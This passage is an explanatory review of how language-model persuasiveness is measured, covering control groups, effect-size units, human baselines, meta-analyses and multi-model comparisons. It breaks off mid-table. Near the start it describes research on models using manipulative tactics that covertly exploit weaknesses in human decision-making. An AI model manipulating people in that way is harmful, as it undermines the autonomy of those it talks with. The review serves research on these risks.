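# Comparing how persuasive language models are: human baselines, differences between issues, and disagreement between tasks

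## What a persuasion score measures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, computer programs that produce text by predicting how a passage continues. Since the early 2020s, researchers have run experiments to measure how much a conversation with such a model changes what people believe or do. The persuader is the model, or a person in the same role, and the persuadee is the participant whose mind it tries to change. In each experiment the researchers give each persuader a score, and what that score means depends on the comparison group, the scale and the kind of response they recorded.

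Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of the field, define persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. This definition excludes coercion but includes manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. A change of mind therefore adds the same amount to a persuasion score whether it came from sound evidence or a trick, so some researchers record tactics separately. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe the tests behind results that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. They distinguish efficacy (how far the model changes beliefs or behaviour) from propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics), and found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

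### The standard experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a design typical of recent work. A persuadee, recruited through an online survey platform, rates agreement with a statement about British policy on three items scored from 0 to 100, which are averaged. Software then randomly assigns the persuadee to a persuader (a model or a human) or to a control partner. The two exchange typed messages for two to ten turns; the median persuasive conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Nobody tells the persuadee whether the partner is a person. Afterwards the persuadee rates the same items again.

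The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average second ratings. Suppose the persuasion group's average goes from 45 to 58 and the control group's goes from 45 to 46. The effect is 12 points rather than 13, because ratings rose by one point even without persuasion. People reconsider when they see a question twice, or answer a little carelessly the first time, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count that change as persuasion.

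Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, though rarely identical in any one sample. Researchers correct for the leftover difference with a regression, which in its simplest form is

second rating = a + b × first rating + d × treated + error

where "treated" is 1 for persuadees who met a persuader and 0 for the rest, and d is the persuasive effect. If the persuasion group happened to start 2 points higher and b is 0.9, the adjustment takes 1.8 points off the raw difference. It also makes the estimate more precise. When first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the first rating accounts for 64% of the variance in the second, and the margin of error shrinks to about 60% of what it would have been. The model that Hackenburg and colleagues fitted has further terms for the issue, for the persuadee's earlier conversations, and for the individual persuader and persuadee, since both could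 appear in the data many times.

In two of their studies, the models' pooled effect was 13.9 points. This is an average, so it would be the same if every persuadee moved by about 14 points or if half moved by about 28 and the rest didn't move.

A persuasion score is also an average taken minutes after the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people they had tried to persuade again five to ten months later, the models' effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The remaining effect is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, but it is unclear how much of the drop came from people forgetting and how much from their first answers having been polite.

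### Comparison groups

The simplest comparison group has no conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots on two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and college tuition rates for illegal immigrants. Most control participants watched a video unrelated to politics, but some saw a blank page. They had been assigned to watch a campaign video that failed to load, so the researchers moved them into the control group. This comparison measures the effect of the whole experience, including the act of chatting, relative to having no conversation.

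Chatting with a model may itself affect people's responses. *DeliberationBench* (2026) therefore used an active control, a conversation of the same kind about an unrelated, neutral subject (travel). Six of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and merely using a chatbot could plausibly shift opinion on those topics. Subtracting the control group's result leaves the effect of the persuasive content. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also used active controls, with conversations about subjects such as recycling and antibiotics.

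A third kind of control gives people arguments without the conversation. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, control participants turned over information cards that were one-sided, as the model was. A score of zero in that design would mean that the model moved people no further than the cards did, though both could have moved them a good deal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, an advantage of 41%. Those figures imply that the message moved people about 7 points, so the same conversation scores about 10 against people who met no persuasion and about 3 against people who read the message.

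The remaining comparison is with a human persuader, whose effect on the same task is the human baseline. This comparison depends heavily on what the human does. Chen and colleagues showed participants a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate, while their chatbots held conversations with a median of seven turns. On immigration, the chatbots' effect was 20.3 points and the video's was 13.5. This is good evidence about how chatbots compare with campaign advertising, but weaker evidence about how models compare with people, because the two treatments differ in length and in whether the participant can reply.

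### Points, standardised differences and odds

Most of these experiments report percentage points, but the points are of several kinds.

| Experiment | What the researchers recorded | Effect over control | Meaning of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy attitudes | Agreement from 0 to 100 | 13.9 | One step on the scale, averaged over persuadees |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Support, or no support | 20.3 | One more supporter per hundred persuadees |
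| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions (second study) | A completed signature | 19.7 | One more signer per hundred persuadees |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | Share of a £1 bonus given away | 21.3 | One more penny per persuadee |

The table does not show that persuasion worked better on immigration than on British policy. Chen and colleagues asked for answers on a five-point scale and then counted any degree of support as 1 and everything else as 0, which can exaggerate or hide a shift in opinion. If a hundred people all move from 45 to 55 on a 0–100 scale, the average rises by 10 points and the share above the midpoint rises from 0 to 100%. If they all move from 20 to 30, the average still rises by 10 points, but the share above the midpoint stays at 0. Recoding can also change how models rank. On the minimum wage, Grok 4 had the smallest effect of four models on the five-point scale,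 but a slightly larger effect than GPT-4.1 once the answers were converted to yes or no (12.7 points versus 11.7). That gap is about the size of each estimate's standard error, so it may be chance.

Relative percentages can also mislead. Hackenburg and colleagues report that models told to argue with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given a basic instruction, which is a difference of 2.26 points (10.60 versus 8.34).

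To combine studies with different scales, researchers often use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of spread:

g = J × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

J is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants in total. It lowers the result by 2% with 40 people and makes no visible difference with thousands. The standard deviation in the denominator affects g far more. A shift of 10 points is a g of 0.5 on an issue where ratings have a standard deviation of 20, but 0.29 where opinion is split and the standard deviation is 35. Researchers also differ over which standard deviation to use. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues divided the change in attitude by the standard deviation of the first ratings. Dividing by the standard deviation of the changes themselves, which is usually smaller, would have given a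 larger number from the same data.

The meaning of a g also depends on which groups are compared. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies, some with 5-point scales, some with 101-point scales and one with a yes-or-no outcome, and obtained g = 0.02. It compared people whom models tried to persuade with people whom humans tried to persuade. The result therefore means that the models of that period, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did about as well as humans, not that they had no effect.

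Some researchers prefer the odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in the other. An odds ratio gives little idea of how many people changed their minds unless the control group's percentage is also given. If support is 10% in the control group and 20% after persuasion, the odds go from 0.11 to 0.25, a ratio of 2.25. The same 10-point rise from 50% to 60% takes the odds from 1 to 1.5, a ratio of only 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.25 means a rise of 19 points if support starts at 50%, but little more than one point if it starts at 1%. Among persuadees who at first opposed the statement, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% ended up supporting it after talking with a model, against 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. Those leads of 24 and 14 points correspond to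 odds ratios of about 2.9 and 1.8.

### The ceiling on a bounded scale

A persuadee who starts at 80 can rise by only 20 points, because the scale ends at 100. This limit lowers scores and hides differences between persuaders. For example, one model might be able to add 15 points and another 30 on a scale with no upper limit. They would score 15 and 30 with persuadees who start at 50, 15 and 20 with those who start at 80, and 10 each with those who start at 90.

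Hackenburg and colleagues chose their first ten issues partly for moderate public support, to keep persuadees away from both ends of the scale. Within an issue, how far persuadees move still depends on where they start. Across their experiments, the average condition moved persuadees by 9.4 points overall and moved those who had initially disagreed by 15.2 points. In the later study with human experts, the models' lead over humans was 8.7 points for persuadees at the 25th percentile of first ratings and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this may partly be because people who already agreed had less room to move. Opponents might also be easier for a model to move for other reasons, and the two explanations can't be separated using the ratings alone.

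One could divide each shift by the room available, so that a move from 80 to 90 counts as a half and a move from 40 to 50 as a sixth. But a move from 98 to 99 would also count as a half, so small slips of the hand near the end of the scale would have a large effect. In their second study, Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by having the chatbot always argue against the view the persuadee had just expressed. This gave everyone room to move, but the persuadees urged to support a policy came from a different population than those urged to oppose it.

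Yes-or-no outcomes have the same limit. If 70% of the control group signs a petition, no persuader can score more than 30 percentage points.

### Attitude, intention, action and perceived persuasiveness

An attitude is what persuadees think of a statement, an intention is what they say they will do, and an action is what they then do. Akbulut and colleagues measure all three, with a belief rating from 0 to 100, a commitment in principle, and a commitment of money. In the petition experiments, persuadees who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate page, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press a button. Hackenburg and colleagues counted only those who finished. Signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away part of a £1 bonus that the researchers have just supplied costs persuadees little, so neither result necessarily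 applies to a vote or a large donation.

To measure perceived persuasiveness, participants judge the message or the partner instead of reporting their own position. Many early studies asked people which of two texts was more convincing. According to Jones and Bergen, such judgements are only weakly related to actual effectiveness. Someone who already agreed with an argument may call it excellent without changing their position at all. Persuadees may also rate the partner's arguments higher because they notice that they have changed their minds. Hölbling and colleagues preferred outcomes close to real belief or behaviour wherever a study offered them, but two of their 12 estimates are based on perceived effectiveness alone.

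### Comparing a model with a human, another model or another task

Comparing a model with a human requires persuadees from the same pool, as well as the same statements, goal and medium. Taking the human figure from an earlier study breaks the first condition. Chen and colleagues criticise this practice but had to use it for the minimum wage, because their own human video had failed to load. Their earlier study put the human effect at 9.7 points. When they reweighted its participants to resemble the new sample, the estimate fell to 5.9, so the models' 13.6-point effect was 2.3 times the human baseline instead of 1.4 times. Even in the same medium, models and humans can differ greatly in speed and length. In the chat window that Hackenburg and colleagues gave to both, models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Researchers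 have to decide whether to count that speed as part of the persuader's ability or to equalise it.

A comparison of two models should use the same issues, control group, recruitment period and instruction to the model, and the sample must be large enough to detect a difference of a point or two. Chen and colleagues found that the same request for facts and evidence made Claude models more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive, so a ranking based on one shared instruction may not hold under another.

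Comparing scores across tasks requires the same persuader, instruction and population on each, and even then the units differ. The difference between the table's 21.3 points for charity and 13.9 for policy attitudes is not meaningful, because the persuaders and instructions differ as well as the units. The charity figure comes from Claude Opus 4.6 with an instruction written for fundraising, while the attitude figure comes from several models with an instruction to supply information. Researchers can still compare rankings across tasks by checking whether the models or instructions that do best on one outcome also do best on another.

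## Experiments against human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues hired five classes of human persuader and compared each with language models in the chat format described above. Their four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The first tested random laypeople, selected laypeople and elite debaters. In the second, the debaters returned after coaching, and some persuadees talked to a model limited to human speed and message length. Professional canvassers argued about the same policies in the third experiment and raised money for a charity in the fourth. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three policy experiments, each model had an information prompt, which is an instruction to persuade with facts and evidence. The researchers preregistered all four experiments.

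### Five classes of human persuader

The random laypeople were 132 workers from Prolific, an online survey platform, recruited to match the UK population. They had no time to prepare, and the best tenth earned a £10 bonus.

To find more talented amateurs, the researchers first ran a tournament. Over three weeks and four elimination rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of persuadees. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part as selected laypeople.

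All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, choosing the ones they expected to argue best. The researchers paid them to study those positions in advance. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

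Every class of persuader except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 times their effectiveness relative to the models. The bonus averaged about £8 for selected laypeople and £10 for coached debaters.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect over control, in points (95% interval) | Models' lead, in points | Models' effect ÷ human effect |
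|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 | 1.6 |
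| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | About 16 paid hours of research in total, 25 practice conversations, coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The last column is the models' effect (the human effect plus the lead, from the previous two columns) divided by the human effect. For random laypeople, that is (4.7 + 8.2) / 4.7.

The classes differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to judge their talent from the table. Selected laypeople beat random ones by 2.5 points, but they also had practice, advance notice, double the pay and larger prizes. Pay alone doesn't explain the order, since canvassers earned more than four times as much as debaters but had a smaller effect. The intervals for canvassers, selected laypeople and uncoached debaters overlap so much that their order could be due to chance. Random laypeople were clearly less persuasive than the debaters.

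The chat window also limited the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and they couldn't use their voice or facial expressions, which may matter most to canvassers. These restrictions kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but they mean that the human baseline measures how persuasive people are when typing live to strangers.

### The statistical model

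The effects in the table come from the regression introduced earlier, with its further terms written out:

second rating = a + b × first rating + issue + class + c × earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + error

The "class" term replaces "treated" and gives each class its own persuasive effect relative to an active control, a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The "issue" term gives each of the ten policies its own average, and c captures any drift in a persuadee's answers as they have more conversations.

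The persuader and persuadee terms are random intercepts, so the model treats each person's own tendency as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations, about 18 each, and the persuadees in the policy experiments averaged about four. Treating each conversation as independent would therefore make the estimates look more precise than they are.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that individual human persuaders within a class differed little, with a typical spread of 0.7 points after removing chance variation. With 56 debaters, this spread adds only about 0.7/√56, or 0.09 points, to the uncertainty in their average. Hiring more debaters of the same kind would therefore have changed the result very little, though other kinds of expert, such as salespeople or negotiators, might do better.

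In the first two experiments, the highest of the 318 estimates for individual humans was 9.9 points, below the models' average of 13.9. The estimation method pulls each person's estimate towards the class average, so it understates extreme results. Without this adjustment, three estimates were nominally above the models' average at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16 such estimates if all the humans were exactly as persuasive as the models. A dozen or two conversations per person are too few to reliably identify one exceptional persuader, but this result makes it unlikely that many of the people hired were exceptional.

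In the first two experiments, slightly fewer persuadees dropped out when talking to a model. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore calculated worst-case limits, which assume that the extra persuadees who stayed were the ones most favourable to the models. Even under this assumption, the models' lead remained above zero.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

For the second experiment, 43 debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could read their old transcripts, check how far each conversation had moved the persuadee, practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

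The models' lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it, which looks like a larger improvement. The debaters' own gain explains only 1.0 of those 1.9 points. The rest appears to come from the models, whose effect was about 0.9 points lower in the second experiment. (The earlier lead is 6.0 here and 4.6 in the table because the table uses the models' average over three experiments.)

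The constrained models had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep to about 51 words per message, in line with the debaters' habits in the first experiment. The delay was easy to set, but the models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The constrained models ended up averaging 55 words, compared with 59 for the coached debaters.

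This constraint reduced the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points and left them level with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, so either side could still have a small advantage. But most of the models' 4.1-point lead over the debaters depended on how much and how fast the models could write. Random laypeople would still have trailed the constrained models by about 5 points (4.7 versus 9.7), although these two groups took part in different experiments.

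Since length and speed changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims matters most. Unconstrained models made about 37 claims per conversation and constrained ones about 12, and across 13 conditions the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The debaters fit this explanation less well. Their claims increased by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6, yet they then matched constrained models that made 12. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims and included the constrained models, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than models, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. So people may be more persuasive per claim, and the models' advantage may come from making many more claims. However, the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned, and conversations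 with more claims may have differed in other ways.

### Points ahead and times as persuasive

In the table, the models' effect is about 12.9 points over control against each of the first four classes of human persuaders. That is 2.7 times the effect of random laypeople but 1.6 times the effect of elite debaters. The claim that models are "twice as persuasive as humans" can therefore be accurate, too low or too high, depending on whom the researchers hired. A ratio of 2.5 for a new model would show that it is more persuasive than a model with a ratio of 1.6 only if both had the same human opponents.

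Like a ratio, a difference depends on the human baseline, but it is easier to turn into a forecast. If an organisation replaced random laypeople with these models in this kind of chat, the average persuadee's rating would end 8.2 points higher. A ratio is more useful for comparing outcomes measured in different units, such as attitude points and pence. The models' ratio against canvassers was 1.9 on policy attitudes and 3.2 on donations, though those experiments also used different models and instructions.

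The control group also affects the difference and the ratio differently. If the neutral conversation had itself moved ratings 2 points towards the policy, both effects would fall by 2 points, from 12.9 and 4.7 to 10.9 and 2.7. The difference would still be 8.2, but the ratio would rise from 2.7 to 4.0. A ratio from a study with a blank-page control therefore can't be compared with one from a study whose control group read arguments, even if the humans and models were the same.

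### When the human effect is close to zero

The donation experiment shows how fragile a ratio can be. Persuadees talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of eighteen canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The charity suited the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Claude had consistently been the best model in the earlier experiments, so this experiment compared the strongest available model with average professionals.

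Claude raised donations by 21.3 points over control (interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6), a difference of 14.7 points (11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking with Claude, and those who gave also gave more. Claude's effect on donations was 3.2 times the canvassers', which is the basis for the researchers' statement that AI was more than three times as effective.

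The ratio would be 1.8 if the canvassers' true effect were 11.6, the top of its interval, and 14 if it were 1.5, the bottom. These two figures are too crude to serve as an interval for the ratio, because Claude's effect is also uncertain and both effects are measured against the same control group. If that group happened to give unusually little, both estimated effects would be higher.

A method devised by the statistician Edgar Fieller takes this into account. Call the model's effect A, the human effect H and a possible value of their ratio R. If R is right, then A − R × H should be zero apart from sampling error. Fieller's 95% interval contains every R for which

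(A − R × H)² ≤ 1.96² × (V_A + R² × V_H − 2R × C)

V_A and V_H are the squared standard errors of the two effects, and C is their covariance, which measures how much their errors move together. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 2.40 for Claude's effect, 2.58 for the canvassers' and 1.73 for the difference. The variance of the difference is V_A + V_H − 2C, so C is about 4.7.

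For R = 2, A − R × H is 21.3 − 13.2, or 8.1, with a standard error of about 3.7. That is 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a ratio of 2 falls outside the interval. For R = 5, it is −11.7 with a standard error of 11.2, so a ratio of 5 falls inside it. Solving for the limits gives an interval from about 2.1 to about 11.5. "At least twice as effective" is therefore well supported, while "three times" is a central estimate and the true ratio could be much higher. The interval for the difference is much tighter because a direct comparison of Claude with canvassers doesn't need the control group, which had only 341 people.

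The attitude ratios are more stable because the human effects were further from zero relative to their errors. The same method gives intervals of roughly 2.2 to 3.8 for random laypeople and 1.3 to 1.9 for elite debaters, if the groups are treated as independent samples. These intervals don't overlap, so the choice of human baseline affects the ratio more than sampling error does.

At the follow-up five to ten months later, the ratio was misleading on its own because it rose while the models' lead in points shrank. The researchers had not registered this survey in advance, and 2,782 persuadees from the policy experiments answered it, about 69% of the total. The models' remaining effect was 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, with an interval from −1.1 to 1.9. The ratio therefore rose from 1.8 to almost 5, while the models' lead fell from 5.6 points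 to 1.5.

Fieller's method gives no upper limit for the ratio here, as is always the case when the interval for the human effect includes zero. The confidence set includes every ratio above about 1.4, and also every ratio below about −0.5 because the human effect may have been slightly negative. The difference of 1.5 points still has an ordinary interval, from 0.5 to 2.4. Neither persuader had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation decision about four and a half months later, when the difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0).

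### Earlier tests against laypeople

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either another online participant or GPT-4. In some of the 12 conditions, the opponent received personal details about the participant for tailoring its arguments. In the experiment's 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, which covers 820 people, GPT-4 with personal details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% compared with a human opponent (interval 26.3% to 161.4%). Without the details, the increase was 21.3% and could easily have been due to chance.

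The figures 1.82 and 1.21 are odds ratios comparing GPT-4 with a human persuader, so they don't mean that GPT-4 was "1.82 times as persuasive" in the sense used above. If half the participants had moved to greater agreement after debating a human, these ratios would imply about 65% with the tailored GPT-4 and 55% with the ordinary one. The comparison also has no control group without a persuader, so we can't divide GPT-4's effect over control by a human's.

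Models compared less favourably with humans in experiments that used single messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, compared short texts by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with texts by laypeople. People who read the models' messages moved about 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale relative to those who read neutral text, and the human messages did about as well. The researchers noted that professional campaigners might have written more persuasive messages than the laypeople did.

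### What the pooled studies can show

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, combined the results of 121 experiments and found AI about as persuasive as people, but the AI in those experiments took roles such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. Hölbling and colleagues limited their meta-analysis to language models. They searched five databases up to 22 May 2025, found 112 separate records and kept the seven studies that compared a model directly with human persuaders and reported enough data.

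They pooled the 12 estimates with a random-effects model, which assumes that experiments differ in their true results as well as in their luck:

g in study i = overall average + real deviation of study i + sampling error

Their average is 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. An earlier version of the review, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, included eight studies and had an average of 0.01, so the choice of studies barely affected the result.

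I² describes how much the results disagree. It is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true effects and s² is the typical variance from sampling error. I² was 76%, so only about a quarter of the variation came from sampling error, which larger samples would remove. I² gives the share of the variation that comes from differences in the true effects, not the size of those differences, so a set of very large experiments can have a high I² even if their true effects differ only slightly.

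If each study divided its participants evenly between model and human, the numbers of participants and the I² of 76% imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Another study from the same mix of studies could then have a true g between about −0.2 and 0.25. Although the average is near zero, models did distinctly better in some studies and humans did in others.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain these differences with a regression that had two coefficients for model family, two for subject and one for format. It accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. Relative to GPT-4 models, it put GPT-3 models 0.22 higher and Claude 3 models 0.24 lower. They warned that the regression might be fitting noise. It can't rank models because of the composition of the data.

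| Model family | Format | Subject | Estimates | Participants | g implied by the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Conversation | Quiz | 1 | 708 | −0.07 |
| Claude 3 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 8,411 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 | 600 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 2 | 734 | −0.05 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Propaganda | 1 | 4,116 | −0.10 |
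| GPT-3 | Single message | Health | 2 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Politics | 2 | 1,608 | −0.05 |

Each row is one study, and no two studies share a combination. The regression has five coefficients and an intercept, so it uses six numbers to describe seven study averages. It would fit well even if the differences between studies had nothing to do with the models.

The comparison of Claude with GPT-4 relies almost entirely on two studies of political conversation. Chen and colleagues compared Claude with human campaign advertising, while Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people debating live and gave it personal details in half the comparisons. Claude could therefore score lower because it was weaker, because campaign advertising was a harder baseline than an amateur debater, or because personal details helped GPT-4. GPT-3's apparent advantage over GPT-4 likewise relies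 on two health studies. Participants rated how effective the messages seemed in the GPT-3 study, but reported their own views and intentions in the GPT-4 study.

The quiz row is another reason for doubt, because the coefficients imply that humans were slightly more persuasive than Claude, while the only experiment in that row, by Schoenegger and colleagues, found that Claude was more persuasive. A usable ranking would require testing several models against the same humans, on the same subjects and in the same format.

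### A newer synthesis

In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system of language models that searches for studies, extracts their results and pools them. They ran it in July 2026 on the question of whether models out-persuade humans, and it obtained g = 0.14 (interval 0.06 to 0.23, I² = 88%). They describe this as close to the 0.02 that human reviewers had found, because earlier work on reanalysis accepted gaps of up to 0.20. That tolerance is too generous here because the disputed effects are roughly that size.

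The new figure is not good evidence that the answer has changed. The system's list of included studies has Bai and colleagues' three experiments twice, apparently from a journal article and a preprint with a different title, so they supply six of the 20 estimates. The question also allowed any control message not written by a language model, which makes the comparison group broader than human persuaders. The earlier meta-analysis's lead author confirmed that another included study was about preferences between messages, not persuasion. Despite the date of the search, every study on the list is from 2025 or earlier.

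Both syntheses also leave out at least two large experiments. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared messages by 24 models with messages by human researchers in a sample of 25,982 people, more than the seven studies in the earlier pool combined. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against human experts in a sample of 4,955 people.

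### From no difference to a clear lead

Sampling error alone cannot explain the gap between the null result from the studies up to 2025 and the models' lead in 2026. Assuming the second ratings in the 2026 experiments had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, leads of 4.6 to 8.2 points would correspond to a g of about 0.15 to 0.33, which is above the pooled interval's upper limit of 0.09. Most of that range lies within the spread of true effects estimated above, so the remaining question is which features of a study put its effect near the top of that spread.

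Hackenburg and colleagues used more skilled human persuaders than the laypeople and crowd workers in several earlier studies. That should have reduced the models' lead, so the persuaders' skill doesn't explain why the lead was larger.

Format explains more, since seven of the 12 pooled estimates come from single messages, where a model can't reply to objections or use its speed. In the 2026 experiments, taking away the models' speed and length removed 4.2 points. Subtracting that from their 8.2-point lead over random laypeople leaves 4.0. The information prompt may account for some of the remainder, since a similar instruction added 2.26 points in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Subtracting that too leaves about 1.7 points, or a g of roughly 0.06, which is inside the pooled interval. But the prompt works partly by increasing the number of claims, as length does,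 so this calculation probably subtracts some of the same advantage twice. The true remainder is more likely between 1.7 and 4.0 points.

It also matters whether the human persuaders were live. Almost half the participants in the pool were in Chen and colleagues' comparison with campaign advertising, and most of the others read prepared texts. Only three of the 12 estimates, covering 1,308 of the 17,422 participants, compared a model with a person typing in the same conversation. Two are from Salvi and colleagues and one is from Schoenegger and colleagues. All three favoured the model, two of them significantly. The 2026 result therefore agrees with the few older estimates that also used live human persuaders.

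The effect of newer models is the hardest to isolate. When Hölbling and colleagues added studies to their average by date, the average began below zero and rose to about zero by 2025, but conversations and personalised arguments also became more common over those years. Improvements since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in their pool, could explain the remaining 1.7 to 4.0 points, but so could differences in the issues or participants. To find out, researchers would have to test old and new models in the same chat window, with the same instruction and the same human opponents.

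## Experiments that test several models under one design

Some researchers have compared several models under the same conditions. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence of how stable a ranking is than of which current model is most persuasive.

### Seven models on two issues

Chen and colleagues compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988. The chatbots argued for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants and against a $15 minimum wage. About 2,000 people talked to each of four models. Half the conversations used a plain prompt, which asked the model to persuade but didn't say how. The other half used the information prompt from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

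The table gives each persuader's effect relative to control, with standard errors in brackets. For each issue, the first column gives the effect on the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side, in percentage points, and the second gives the average shift in steps on the five-point answer scale.

| Persuader | Immigration, yes or no | Immigration, five-point | Minimum wage, yes or no | Minimum wage, five-point |
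|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 (1.4) | 0.64 (0.03) | 15.9 (1.2) | 0.58 (0.03) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 (1.3) | 0.56 (0.03) | 14.1 (1.2) | 0.52 (0.03) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 (1.3) | 0.57 (0.03) | 11.7 (1.1) | 0.52 (0.03) |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 (1.3) | 0.51 (0.03) | 12.7 (1.1) | 0.46 (0.03) |
| Human video | 13.5 (1.3) | 0.41 (0.03) | 5.9 (0.8), reweighted from an earlier study | not available |

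Claude Sonnet 4 came first in every column. The order of GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 on the minimum wage depended on the outcome, but only under the information prompt. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 was ahead on both outcomes. Under the information prompt, it moved the average answer slightly further than Grok 4 (0.49 steps versus 0.45) but turned fewer people into opponents of the increase (10.3 points versus 13.2). GPT-4.1 may have weakened more people's support for the increase without turning them against it.

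For the second experiment, in November 2025, the researchers recruited 6,157 people and replaced three of the models with newer ones. Each chatbot now argued against the view of the person it was trying to persuade, which gives four combinations of issue and side. The effects below are in percentage points on the yes-or-no outcome.

| Chatbot's position | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
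|---|---|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition | 31.4 (2.3) | 22.5 (2.3) | 25.2 (2.2) | 19.1 (2.2) |
| Against in-state tuition | 7.1 (2.3) | 9.1 (2.3) | 5.2 (2.4) | 4.9 (2.3) |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 20.1 (3.9) | 17.5 (3.8) | 15.2 (3.9) | 13.3 (3.6) |
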